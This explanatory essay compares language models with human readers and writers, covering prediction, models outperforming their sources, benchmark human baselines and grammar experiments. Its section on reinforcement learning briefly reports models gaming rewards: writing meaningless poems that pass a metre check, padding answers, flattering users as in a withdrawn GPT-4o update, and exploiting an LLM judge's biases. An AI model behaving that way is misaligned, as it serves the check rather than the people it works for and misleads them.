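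They give three causes. The first is the amount of training text. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. The second is long-term memory. After seeing the fact a few times, a model will complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", but many readers never learned this or have forgotten it. The third is short-term memory. A transformer, the type of network behind most current models, has direct access to every earlier word of the text it is processing. When a passage repeats, models can give the repeated words a probability close to 1, whereas people recall them much less well. Readers also tend to stall on sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb, while model probabilities imply only mild difficulty.

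Oh and Linzen describe the evidence for the memory explanations as preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts that did not vary the demands on memory in a controlled way. Models diverge from human readers, but *Clozing the Gap* (2026) finds that their probabilities still predict reading times better than the traditional cloze task, in which researchers count how many people guess each next word in an incomplete sentence. One likely reason is that any realistic cloze study has too few volunteers to distinguish a word that one person in a million would guess from a word that nobody would guess.

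A model can predict text better than people and still write worse, as GPT-2 did when people's writing was far more coherent than its own. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor has to spread its probability over everything that might plausibly come next, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense, whereas a writer needs only one good continuation. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a good predictor may still be poor at planning, and that the models' lead over people in prediction may partly reflect their wider general knowledge.

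As a model gets better at predicting human text, it also gets better at predicting bad writing. If a story opens clumsily, the most accurate prediction is that it will continue clumsily. The models' memory should help directly with some tasks, such as keeping names consistent through a long document or recognising a rare idiom, but the quality of their prose depends a lot on how developers turn the predictions into writing.

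### Averaging out other people's mistakes

One way to improve on the sources is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how the model picks its words. Lower temperatures favour the most likely words. If three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the model picks them at those rates at a temperature of 1, but at about 78%, 20% and 2% at a temperature of 0.5. Near zero, it picks the most likely word almost every time, which amounts to a majority vote among the people whose text it learned from.

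Suppose many amateur translators face a difficult German word. Each has a 40% chance of translating it correctly and a 10% chance of choosing each of six wrong words. A model that learns these frequencies and picks each word as often as the translators do is also right 40% of the time. If it always picks the most common word instead, it is right every time, even though no translator it learned from has more than a 40% chance of being right.

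The vote can also make things worse, because it removes mistakes that people make independently but reinforces the ones they share. For example, the German word "eventuell" means "possibly", but English speakers easily mistake it for "eventually". If 40% of the translators write "possibly", 50% write "eventually" and the rest write something else, always taking the most likely word gives the wrong answer every time.

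Zhang and colleagues call it "transcendence" when a model outperforms every source it learned from, and they demonstrated it in chess, where skill has an agreed numerical scale. They trained small models on records of online games between players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received only the moves and results as text, without the rules or a view of the board. At a temperature close to zero, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 played at a level of about 1500. A 1500-rated player normally takes more than 90% of the points against a 1000-rated opponent. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where the better move mattered a great deal. This fits the idea that the model's choice of move works like a vote among the players it learned from, because weak players often play reasonably for most of a game and then make one serious blunder, and different players blunder in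 different ways.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the players it learned from were less varied. They found that players' moves in the same position differed less as the rating limit rose. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts can't.

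Models can also surpass their sources without a vote if people mostly write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 10% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 50%. If lawyers wrote 90% of the legal text in the training data, and cryptographers 90% of the text on cryptography, a model that imitates each subject's writers in proportion to how much they wrote scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The theorem doesn't apply here because the better source on each subject is more likely to be the one answering. Developers can strengthen the effect by choosing the text, for example by training a model further on admired authors' books.

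*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both mechanisms on invented facts about fictional people and places, so the models could not have seen the answers in pretraining. When 100 simulated experts each had only 20% of the facts right and their errors were independent, a model trained on their writing got more than 80% right. When the experts specialised, a model could reach almost perfect accuracy even though each expert had only 1% of the facts right. This required enough experts, each writing mainly about their own speciality.

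Some questions were harder because they required combining two facts, and no single expert knew both. Naming the capital of an author's home country, for instance, requires knowing the country and its capital. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names and relations tend to appear together. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step, as reasoning models do.

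These mechanisms seem more likely to reduce a model's errors than to improve its style. Misspellings, grammatical slips and wrong dates are mostly rare and scattered, so a model should be able to avoid many of the mistakes in its sources. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, though that experiment did not test whether the models surpassed the people they had learned from. Style is different because the best choice is often rare. If a thousand writers voted on how to finish "eyes as blue as the", "sky" or "sea" would probably win, and a good novelist would avoid both. The pooled text includes the work of the best writers, but a majority vote tends to discard what makes it distinctive.

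### Rewards in place of imitation

Reinforcement learning can take a model further because it doesn't reward resemblance to human text. In chess, the models that imitated weak players stopped improving at a rating of about 1500. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned by playing against itself, with winning as its reward. It had no human games to copy, so the quality of human play didn't limit it, and it overtook Stockfish, a program already far stronger than any human.

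After reinforcement learning, a chatbot still produces its answer one token at a time, but the probability it gives a token reflects which tokens led to high rewards as well as an estimate of what a person would write next. This answers a common objection, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, that reinforcement learning only adds layers to a machine that still basically runs on next-token prediction.

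How far this can go depends on the reward. When a program can check the answer, a model can keep improving even where no human example exists. A few language tasks come close to this. A program can check a poem's metre, or compare an answer about a contract with a key that lawyers have agreed on. Even then, a model can learn to satisfy the check without serving its purpose, for instance by writing a meaningless poem in perfect metre.

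Most of what people value in writing has no such check, so developers use human preferences. They usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will choose. The reward model gives each answer a score r. In the standard version, the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If judges who see two equally good answers choose the longer one 60% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices will score the longer answer about 0.4 higher, because 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)) is about 0.6. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to pad its answers, even if padding doesn't improve them. Flattery can raise the score in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up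 and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Using an LLM judge instead of people makes the ratings cheaper, but the judge has its own biases, which a model can also learn to exploit. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model, which limits this exploitation but also keeps the model closer to imitating human text.

Preference rewards can still produce writing that is better than the judges' own, because most people can recognise good prose that they could not have written. But the training is limited by the differences in quality that judges can detect. Readers who know only English, for example, cannot judge a translation's accuracy, and bilingual editors are scarcer and more expensive. The case that reinforcement learning removes the imitation ceiling is therefore strongest where good work is easy to verify, and much weaker in literary writing, where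 even experts disagree.

### Can text alone teach meaning?

The most serious objection to these replies is that text lacks something a language user needs, which neither averaging nor more data can supply. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language, its words and marks, cannot learn what they mean. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. They define understanding as recovering that intention.

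They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how one speaker will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. Small talk goes well, because replies need only be coherent. When the other islander describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can offer only vague praise. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has nothing useful to offer, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

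The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on how clever the learner is or how much it reads. If two different situations would produce the same text, nobody who sees only the text can tell them apart. People also keep forming new intentions about a changing world, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on form alone will eventually use language differently from someone who can connect words to things. They predict that it would fail any sufficiently sensitive version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to distinguish a machine from a person in written conversation. The limit should appear in functional skills that depend on a particular situation or listener, and much less in grammar, since they accept that models learn a good deal of it.

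Some of Bender and Koller's specific predictions have failed. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", got wrong answers, and argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. In the same year GPT-3, which was such a model, could do sums of this kind. They also asked GPT-2 for help with the bear, and one of its suggestions was to punch the animal and run to the store. Current chatbots routinely give sensible advice on practical emergencies. Bender and Koller also argued that the octopus could keep producing plausible replies without learning meaning only if it memorised infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. That underestimated how well networks generalise. Even the small model of Abreu and colleagues sometimes combined facts into answers that none of its sources had given.

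These failures don't refute the central claim, partly because Bender and Koller limited it to systems trained only to predict text. They accepted that other data could teach meaning to the extent that it reflects what speakers intend, and developers now also train models on captioned images, people's ratings of answers and the results of running programs. The web also contains more information than the messages on the cable, including many descriptions of sticks, bears and what happens when someone uses a stick against a bear.

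Bender and Koller's argument is also compatible with more success by models than its reputation suggests. They discuss translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no matched translations. If such systems became as accurate as those trained on matched translations, Bender and Koller say they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

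Bender and Koller's strictest predictions remain largely untested. They predict that a model trained only on Java code, without any examples of what the programs do, could not work out a program's output. Current models can often do this for short programs, but their training data include documentation, tests and forum posts that show inputs beside outputs, and Bender and Koller agree that such tests supply part of the missing meaning. They also predict that a model trained on text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs could not answer questions about what a photograph shows. Commercial systems learn from pictures paired with words, so their success does not settle this either.

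The most important prediction for linguistic performance is that text-only training leaves a gap that more text can't close. To test this directly, researchers could train two models on the same text, give one of them pictures and practice at acting in the world too, and compare how well they explain a repair to someone holding the broken part. The prediction would fail if the gap between the two models shrank towards zero as the amount of text grew. The prediction that a text-only system would fail a "sufficiently sensitive" Turing test is harder to check. GPT-4.5 passed one version, but it had also learned from human ratings, and a defender of the argument can always reply that the test was not sensitive enough.

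## Why did passing the human score on benchmarks not settle the question?

Models beat the published human scores on tests of natural language understanding (NLU) before GPT-4. Machine-learning researchers typically call a problem solved once the best system surpasses a human baseline, as Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. By that convention, models had solved much of English reading comprehension by early 2023. But Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) report in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that systems with "superhuman" scores often disappointed when people applied them to realistic text, and they attribute much of the mismatch to problems with the human scores and the tests themselves.

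The best-known of these tests are SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE. In SQuAD (2016), a system reads a Wikipedia paragraph and marks the words that answer a question. SQuAD 2.0 (2018) adds questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. GLUE (2018) combines nine tasks on single sentences or pairs of sentences, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The best average score on GLUE rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019, when Nangia and Bowman measured a human score of 87.1 and warned in *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) that little room for improvement was left. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, appeared the same year. When Tedeschi and colleagues checked the public rankings, the human entry was 23rd on GLUE, 8th on SuperGLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0.

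Developers had fine-tuned most of the systems that beat the human score, training them further on examples of each task. ChatGPT, without such training, scored below people on all five SuperGLUE tasks for which Tedeschi and colleagues cite a result.

### Who the humans were

A benchmark's human score usually comes from crowdworkers, people who do short online tasks for pay. The table shows how researchers obtained this score for five of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, according to Tedeschi and colleagues. Scores are out of 100, and the last column gives the best result among the five leading systems.

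| Task | People | Hourly pay | Share of test items people answered | Human score | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | Five crowdworkers per item | $23.75 | 3% | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| MultiRC: judging proposed answers to a question | Four native speakers | Not stated | 100% | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD: filling a gap using a news article | 2,257 crowdworkers | $3.60 | 100% | 91.7 | 96.4 |
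| RTE: whether one text follows from another | Five crowdworkers per item | $17 | 17% | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC: whether a word has the same sense in two contexts | A few annotators, none of them a lexicographer | Not stated | 21% | 80.0 | 77.7 |

On BoolQ, people answered 100 of the 3,245 test questions, while the systems answered them all. With 100 questions, a score of 89 has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the best system's lead of 3.4 points could be due to chance. ReCoRD doesn't have this problem, but Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the large gap between people and systems on it. Workers on the first version of SQuAD earned $9 an hour and were advised to answer five questions in two minutes, so their score may be well below what people can do with more time.

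Whether a system passes the human score also depends on which people are tested. One GLUE task, CoLA, involves judging whether sentences are acceptable English and is scored on a correlation scale. Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers scored 66.4, and linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3. The best system of May 2019 scored 65.4. A later system that scored 69 would have outscored the crowdworkers but not the PhD students.

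The models also saw far more examples than the people they were compared with. Nangia and Bowman gave their workers brief instructions and 20 examples. BERT, a Google model from 2018, had 364,000 training examples for one GLUE task, which asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT scored 89.3% and the workers 80.4%, but BERT's score fell to 77.8% when Nangia and Bowman trained it on only 1,000 examples. They had struggled to write concise instructions that matched the official answers, so the extra examples probably taught BERT how the dataset's makers distinguished similar questions from equivalent ones, which the workers had no chance to learn.

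### When the answer key is wrong

A BoolQ passage describes shower gel as an "effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo". The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. A reader who understands the passage would answer no and be marked wrong.

Enough errors in a test's answer key can turn a human lead into a model lead. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the key is wrong on eight of them. People answer all eight correctly, so they lose eight points. The model has trained on thousands of questions from the same source and learned the habits of the people who wrote the key, so it gives the key's wrong answer on six of the eight and loses only two points.

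| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the 92 questions with a correct key | 89 | 86 |
| Points on the 8 questions with a wrong key | 0 | 6 |
| Published score | 89 | 92 |
| Questions actually answered correctly | 97 | 88 |

These numbers are invented, though the published scores are close to BoolQ's real ones. The reversal happens only if the model shares the answer key's errors, because otherwise those errors lower its score as much as they lower people's. Some keys follow patterns that a model can learn. In CommitmentBank, another SuperGLUE task, a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it", and the system must decide whether "they should abolish it" is true, false or undetermined. Tedeschi and colleagues found that the key's answer is usually "false" when the speaker negates the statement in this way, although a speaker's disbelief doesn't make a statement false.

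Other items are impossible to answer consistently. One MultiRC passage is about an art collector who died at 81. The key marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct answers for his age at death, but marks "81" as wrong. The WiC key treats "fall" as having the same meaning in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work". Tedeschi and colleagues gave six WiC items to 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen, and most participants disagreed with the key on three of them, including this one.

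Tedeschi and colleagues found these errors by reading through the datasets and don't estimate how common they are overall. Nangia and Bowman provide a rough measure for GLUE. They compared people and BERT on only the items where all five workers gave the same answer, which should remove many of the unclear ones. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, BERT led by 85.4% to 80.8% on the full test, but people led by 90.2% to 88.9% on the unanimous items. The lead also switched from BERT to people on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The filter favours people, since it drops the items that divided them. But BERT's score on MRPC also rose, which suggests that some of the dropped items were badly labelled or hard for everyone.

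### Clues and leaked answers

A model can also earn points without understanding the text. The clearest case is the Winograd schema, a pair of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such pairs as a test of intelligence. A program that always picks the nearest noun would be right on one sentence of each pair and wrong on the other, so it would score 50%.

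This design doesn't block clues in the changed word itself. In one pair, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" either repaired or removed. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model can choose "roof" for "repaired" from word associations alone. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that such associations reveal the answer to 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set (13.6%). A program that solved only these and guessed the rest would score about 57%. The best system reached 90.1% in November 2019, so obvious associations cannot explain most of its success.

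Subtler clues probably explain more of the high scores. Researchers led by Yanai Elazar altered Winograd sentences until they made no sense and gave them to RoBERTa, which had scored above 80% on the originals. According to Ananya in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, RoBERTa still picked the expected answer at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers also tightened the scoring and changed how the models were trained, performance dropped significantly. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's original developers, concluded that solving Winograd schemas doesn't show common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them by email in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence.

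Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, is harder to detect. Developers train models on text from the web, which includes benchmarks and discussions of them. If a model has memorised 30% of a test and would get 80% of the remaining items right, it scores 86%. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included parts of DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and of BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check for contamination.

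Contamination can raise scores greatly when a test depends on recall. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a study of BART, a model that answered questions from WebQuestions without any text to consult. Its accuracy was 76% on questions that appeared in its training data, but below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared there. Contamination should matter less for SuperGLUE, whose organisers kept the test answers private, although the passages came from existing public datasets.

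These faults support the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's argument, in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, that outscoring people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from surpassing them at that ability. She was responding to a 2024 headline in *Nature*.

### What a sound baseline requires

In 2025 Wei and colleagues called for human baselines to be more rigorous and more transparent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* turns similar demands into a reporting checklist, and nothing in its rules on human baselines is specific to chemistry or biology. Besides the number of participants and their qualifications, developers must report:

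- how the researchers recruited the participants
- the human results, and a reason if the summary measure differs from the one used for the model
- the test conditions, including what resources people could use
- any differences between the human test and the AI test
- if there is no human baseline, why not, and what other reference point they used

Under these rules, anyone quoting BoolQ's human score of 89.0 would have to add that it came from 100 questions and that the systems answered 32 times as many. Tedeschi and colleagues go further, asking researchers to train participants properly and pay them better, keep the systems' training documents out of the test, replace test items from time to time, and publish every participant's answers. Others could then calculate the best person's score as well as the average. Neither list requires a comparison with professionals, so a baseline could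 meet every requirement without showing how well professionals perform.

Reporting still falls short in a related area, studies in which people judge long texts written by models. *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, by Mei, Hsu and colleagues, reviewed 284 such papers from 2023 to 2025 and used a language model to help analyse more than 1,800 others. The papers often left out details needed to interpret or repeat the judgements. Readers need much the same information about judges as about people who take a test.

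### The faults cut both ways

If a human score is unreliable, it can't show whether models or people are better. Tedeschi and colleagues found no real evidence that the models of 2023 were superhuman, but also none that humans were still ahead.

Some of the usual methods overstate how well people perform. For most SuperGLUE tasks, researchers took the majority answer of several workers. If each of five workers is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. A model with a score of 90% would then fall below the panel's score even though it outperformed every worker on it. Errors in the answer key also limit how high a model can score once it stops imitating them. On the test with eight wrong answers, a model that understood everything would score 92, the same as the flawed one.

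Critics have also had trouble finding failures that last. In May 2019, always giving the most common answer scored 65.1% on GLUE's Winograd task, and no system in the ranking did better. People scored 95.9%. Nangia and Bowman called such tasks "a serious (and sometimes unacknowledged) blind spot". One month later a system scored 89.0%. In 2023 Tedeschi and colleagues pointed to MathQA, a set of math word problems on which people scored 87% and the best systems 54.2%. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that by 2025 models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is a different test, but a model that can solve its problems is unlikely to have much trouble with MathQA's.

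A critic can answer that success on an example earlier models failed is weak evidence that a later model has gained the underlying ability. The published example may have been in its training data, in which case the model could get it right without being any better at others like it. Testing the model on new items of the same kind would settle whether the weakness remains. Repeated success on new items weakens the critics' general argument, but it doesn't correct the flaws in the old human scores.

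### Text comprehension in 2026

Many text benchmarks can no longer rank the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks covering reading, knowledge, reasoning and code. It calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level any model has reached. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises the study as finding that 29 of the 60 were highly or very highly saturated, including 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old.

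Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1:

S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. Suppose the scores are 92% and 90% on a test with 10,000 items. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the SE using the square root of the number of items, here 100, to stop very large tests from dominating the results. That gives an SE of about 4 points, an R of about 0.5 and an index of 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000 items, the SE would be 0.4 points and the index practically zero. The count of 29 therefore depends heavily on this choice. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the overall order of benchmarks from most to least saturated changed little.

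The index also doesn't use human scores, which Akhtar and colleagues left out of the definition because they are often missing or inconsistently measured. The index would be the same whether the five best models had nearly equal scores well below the human level or well above it. Saturation also affects how to read trends over time, since a score close to its maximum can't rise much further.

HellaSwag and WinoGrande no longer separate the leading models, and MMLU is close to that point. MMLU has some 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects and tests knowledge more than reading. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models score above 90% on it and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. It adds that developers may leave out a benchmark for reasons other than high scores,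 such as cost.

Few, if any, widely used text-comprehension benchmarks still show people ahead of models under a human baseline that meets the 2025 requirements. The leads that remain in older results are weak evidence. In the 2023 SuperGLUE results, people scored 100% on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and the best system scored 99.4%. That is a difference of three questions out of 500, and people had answered only 100 of them. The human lead on WiC depends on an answer key that many readers dispute. On XTREME, which covers dozens of languages, people led by eight points overall, but the systems they were compared with are now more than three years old. More recently, *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) reports that people succeed at judging plausibility where models do not. Controlled experiments on grammar and sentence meaning can test such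 claims better than the old rankings, because researchers can give people and models the same new sentences.

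## Do models handle grammar and sentence meaning better than people?

In controlled experiments published in 2025 and 2026, the stronger models usually beat ordinary adults when the right answer depended on a sentence's literal meaning or a textbook grammar rule, but they often did worse than people when it depended on what a speaker would normally mean. The human participants were mostly online volunteers and exam candidates, and the newest models tested were from 2025.

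### Sentences that mislead readers

"While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is a garden-path sentence, whose opening leads readers to a wrong interpretation. Most readers first think the man hunted the deer. But "ran" needs a subject, and only "the deer" can be it, so readers have to go back and end the first clause at "hunted". Many never fully give up the first interpretation.

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on four types of garden-path sentence and three other difficult structures. Native English speakers, recruited online, saw a sentence one word at a time, two words a second, and could not look back. They then had five seconds to answer a question about it, and a late answer counted as wrong. Each person saw only one test sentence, to prevent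 fatigue and practice effects, and ten people answered each question. The models received the whole sentence at once, after a few worked examples that did not use the difficult structures.

People averaged 25.8% on the garden-path sentences and 32.4% on the other three structures. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 scored 46.8% and 93.7%, respectively. The table gives the results by structure, in per cent. The high-effort scores are the low-effort scores plus the gains that Amouyal and colleagues report. The last column gives GPT-5's low-effort scores on a version of each sentence without the difficulty.

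| Example | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort | GPT-5, plain version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 13.3 | 32 | 87 | 27 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | 18.5 | 45 | 81 | 80 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | 29.7 | 45 | 92 | 53 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | 41.7 | 65 | 94 | 98 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | 28.0 | 83 | 82 | 94 |
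| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | 32.3 | 98 | 98 | 95 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | 36.9 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

The figure of 46.8% makes GPT-5 look more confused by garden paths than it was. The plain version of the first example is "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", and the question is "Did the man hunt the deer?" The official answer is no, because the sentence doesn't say what he hunted. GPT-5 scored only 27% on plain sentences of this type and people only 19%, even though this word order contains no grammatical trick. Readers who assume he was hunting the deer are making a sensible guess. The garden-path structure clearly did mislead GPT-5 in sentences like the ones about the chef and the married soldiers, where it scored 33 and 35 points lower than on the plain versions. Most of that gap disappeared when GPT-5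 worked for longer.

More reasoning and larger size did not always help. Meta's 11-billion-parameter Llama model scored 60.3% on garden paths, while its 90-billion-parameter model scored only 33.3%. Two 14-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, did worse than people. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that the other structures mainly strain working memory, which models have more of than people, whereas a garden path requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation. They have not yet tested this explanation.

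The people tested got one quick look at each sentence, whereas people normally read at their own pace and reread when a sentence stops making sense. A third of the available points is a poor score even for "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", which few adults would misread on paper. The experiment shows that strong models understand difficult sentences better than people reading under these conditions, but not how the models compare with careful readers.

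### Grammar as schools teach it

The test-takers had more time and more reason to try in KoGEM, a Korean grammar test. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) built it from 1,524 multiple-choice questions in official Korean exams and described it in *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM*. For two of the four exams, they took human scores from published statistics based on more than 10,000 responses. For the other two, they collected at least ten responses per question from paid crowdworkers.

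Of the 27 models, only o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, beat the human average, by 18 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came next, three points below the human average, and GPT-4o was five points below.

| Category | People | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonology (sound patterns) | 66.7 | 71.8 | 47.4 |
| Morphology (how words are built) | 57.0 | 79.5 | 52.6 |
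| Syntax (sentence structure) | 64.8 | 80.1 | 64.4 |
| Semantics (meaning and use) | 70.8 | 89.4 | 74.6 |
| Norms (official spelling and pronunciation) | 54.3 | 79.1 | 46.8 |
| All questions | 63.0 | 81.0 | 60.0 |

The exams test prescriptive grammar, the rules and terms that schools teach. Koreans who can't name a part of speech still use it correctly, so a higher score on KoGEM reflects textbook knowledge and is weak evidence of better spoken Korean. The exam papers are also public, and o1-preview's training data may include some of the questions.

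Its lead was smallest in phonology, at five points. In Korean, neighbouring sounds change one another in ways the spelling doesn't always show. A native speaker can hear these changes by saying the word, but a model trained on text has to work from the letters. On questions about these changes, people beat the average model by more than 35 points, the largest gap among the test's 16 subcategories. The average model also trailed people by about 33 points on pragmatics, the use of language in context. Kim and colleagues report that models improved substantially when given the kind of knowledge people pick up from experience.

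### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

Speakers know far more about their own grammar than exams cover, and linguists usually study this knowledge by asking people whether a sentence sounds right. Researchers disagree about whether they can question models in the same way. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models gave less accurate or less consistent judgments than people. In one of them, by Dentella and colleagues, people could reread the sentences. When Goldberg and colleagues repeated the study and restricted rereading, human accuracy fell and the gap between people and models closed.

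Leivada and colleagues object that the restriction favours models, which don't share the limits of human memory. The objection seems right for written language, since readers can nearly always look back. It applies equally to the garden-path experiment, where people couldn't look back.

Other researchers object to asking models to judge sentences, because a model might know a grammatical rule but handle the request badly. Jennifer Hu and colleagues instead compared the probabilities a model gives to two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. They found that the more probable sentence tends to be the one people accept.

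Leivada and colleagues tested what such probabilities reveal, using eight openly available models and 50 sentences with four variants each. One of the originals was "John was craving a glass of cold water". The variants replaced the last two words with:

- "cold beer", which is less common but perfectly normal
- "water cold", which is ungrammatical
- "cold tears", which is grammatical but a strange thing to crave
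- "cold laptops", which is grammatical but makes no sense as a drink

Relative to the original sentence, all eight models assigned lower probabilities to the last three kinds of sentence than to the first. But none gave the ungrammatical sentences a lower probability than the ones like "cold tears", and all eight gave the lowest probability to the ones like "cold laptops". A low probability therefore indicates that something is odd about a sentence, but not that its grammar is at fault.

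This limits what researchers can infer from the probability of a single sentence. It is weaker evidence against Hu's method, because her pairs are meant to differ only in grammar, so little else could explain a difference in probability. It also doesn't show that people do better than models, since no people took part.

In a third approach, people and models rate the acceptability of sentences on a scale. The results suggest that whether it is better to ask a model for ratings or use its probabilities depends on the model. Lappin describes a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues in which GPT-4o rated sentences on request. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with people's, where 1 would mean that both put the sentences in exactly the same order. For two smaller models, ratings given on request correlated better with people's than probabilities did, at 0.88 against 0.72 for one model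 and 0.84 against 0.79 for the other. But LLaVA-1.5, which its developers had not trained to follow instructions, reached only 0.39 when asked, although its probabilities matched human ratings well.

Agreement with human ratings has improved a great deal since 2017, when the best network in a study by Lau and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.53, though that study used different sentences and a different type of correlation. But this kind of test can't show that models are better than people, because it treats the human ratings as the correct answers. A model could still predict the group's average rating better than most individual raters do, and comparing it with individual raters would be a fair way to find out.

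### What people mean by "if"

Suppose Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50", and Paul doesn't mow it. Most people conclude that he didn't get the money. This doesn't follow logically, because he might have earned €50 by cooking dinner. Now suppose she says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", and John isn't hungry. Many people conclude that the pizza is there anyway. Linguists call this second kind of sentence a biscuit conditional. Both conclusions go beyond the literal meaning, because listeners assume that the money depends on the mowing but that the pizza doesn't depend on John's appetite.

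In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) gave stories of this kind to 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. They excluded people who reported language disorders or neurodivergence, or who failed too many simple check questions, so the sample was probably more uniform than the general population. The models did as well as people on control questions, where the "if" part was true and the story stated the outcome. When the "if" part was false, people drew the expected conclusion about 88% of the time for sentences like the one about the lawn and 57% of the time for biscuit conditionals. Models did much worse overall, and the language made almost no difference.

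Most of the models applied a single rule to both kinds of sentence. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept to strict logic and rarely drew either conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the conclusion 11% of the time for the first kind and 3% for biscuit conditionals. Another eight read "if" as "only if" in both. One of these, Llama 3.3, scored 97% on the first kind, higher than people, but 17% on biscuit conditionals. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

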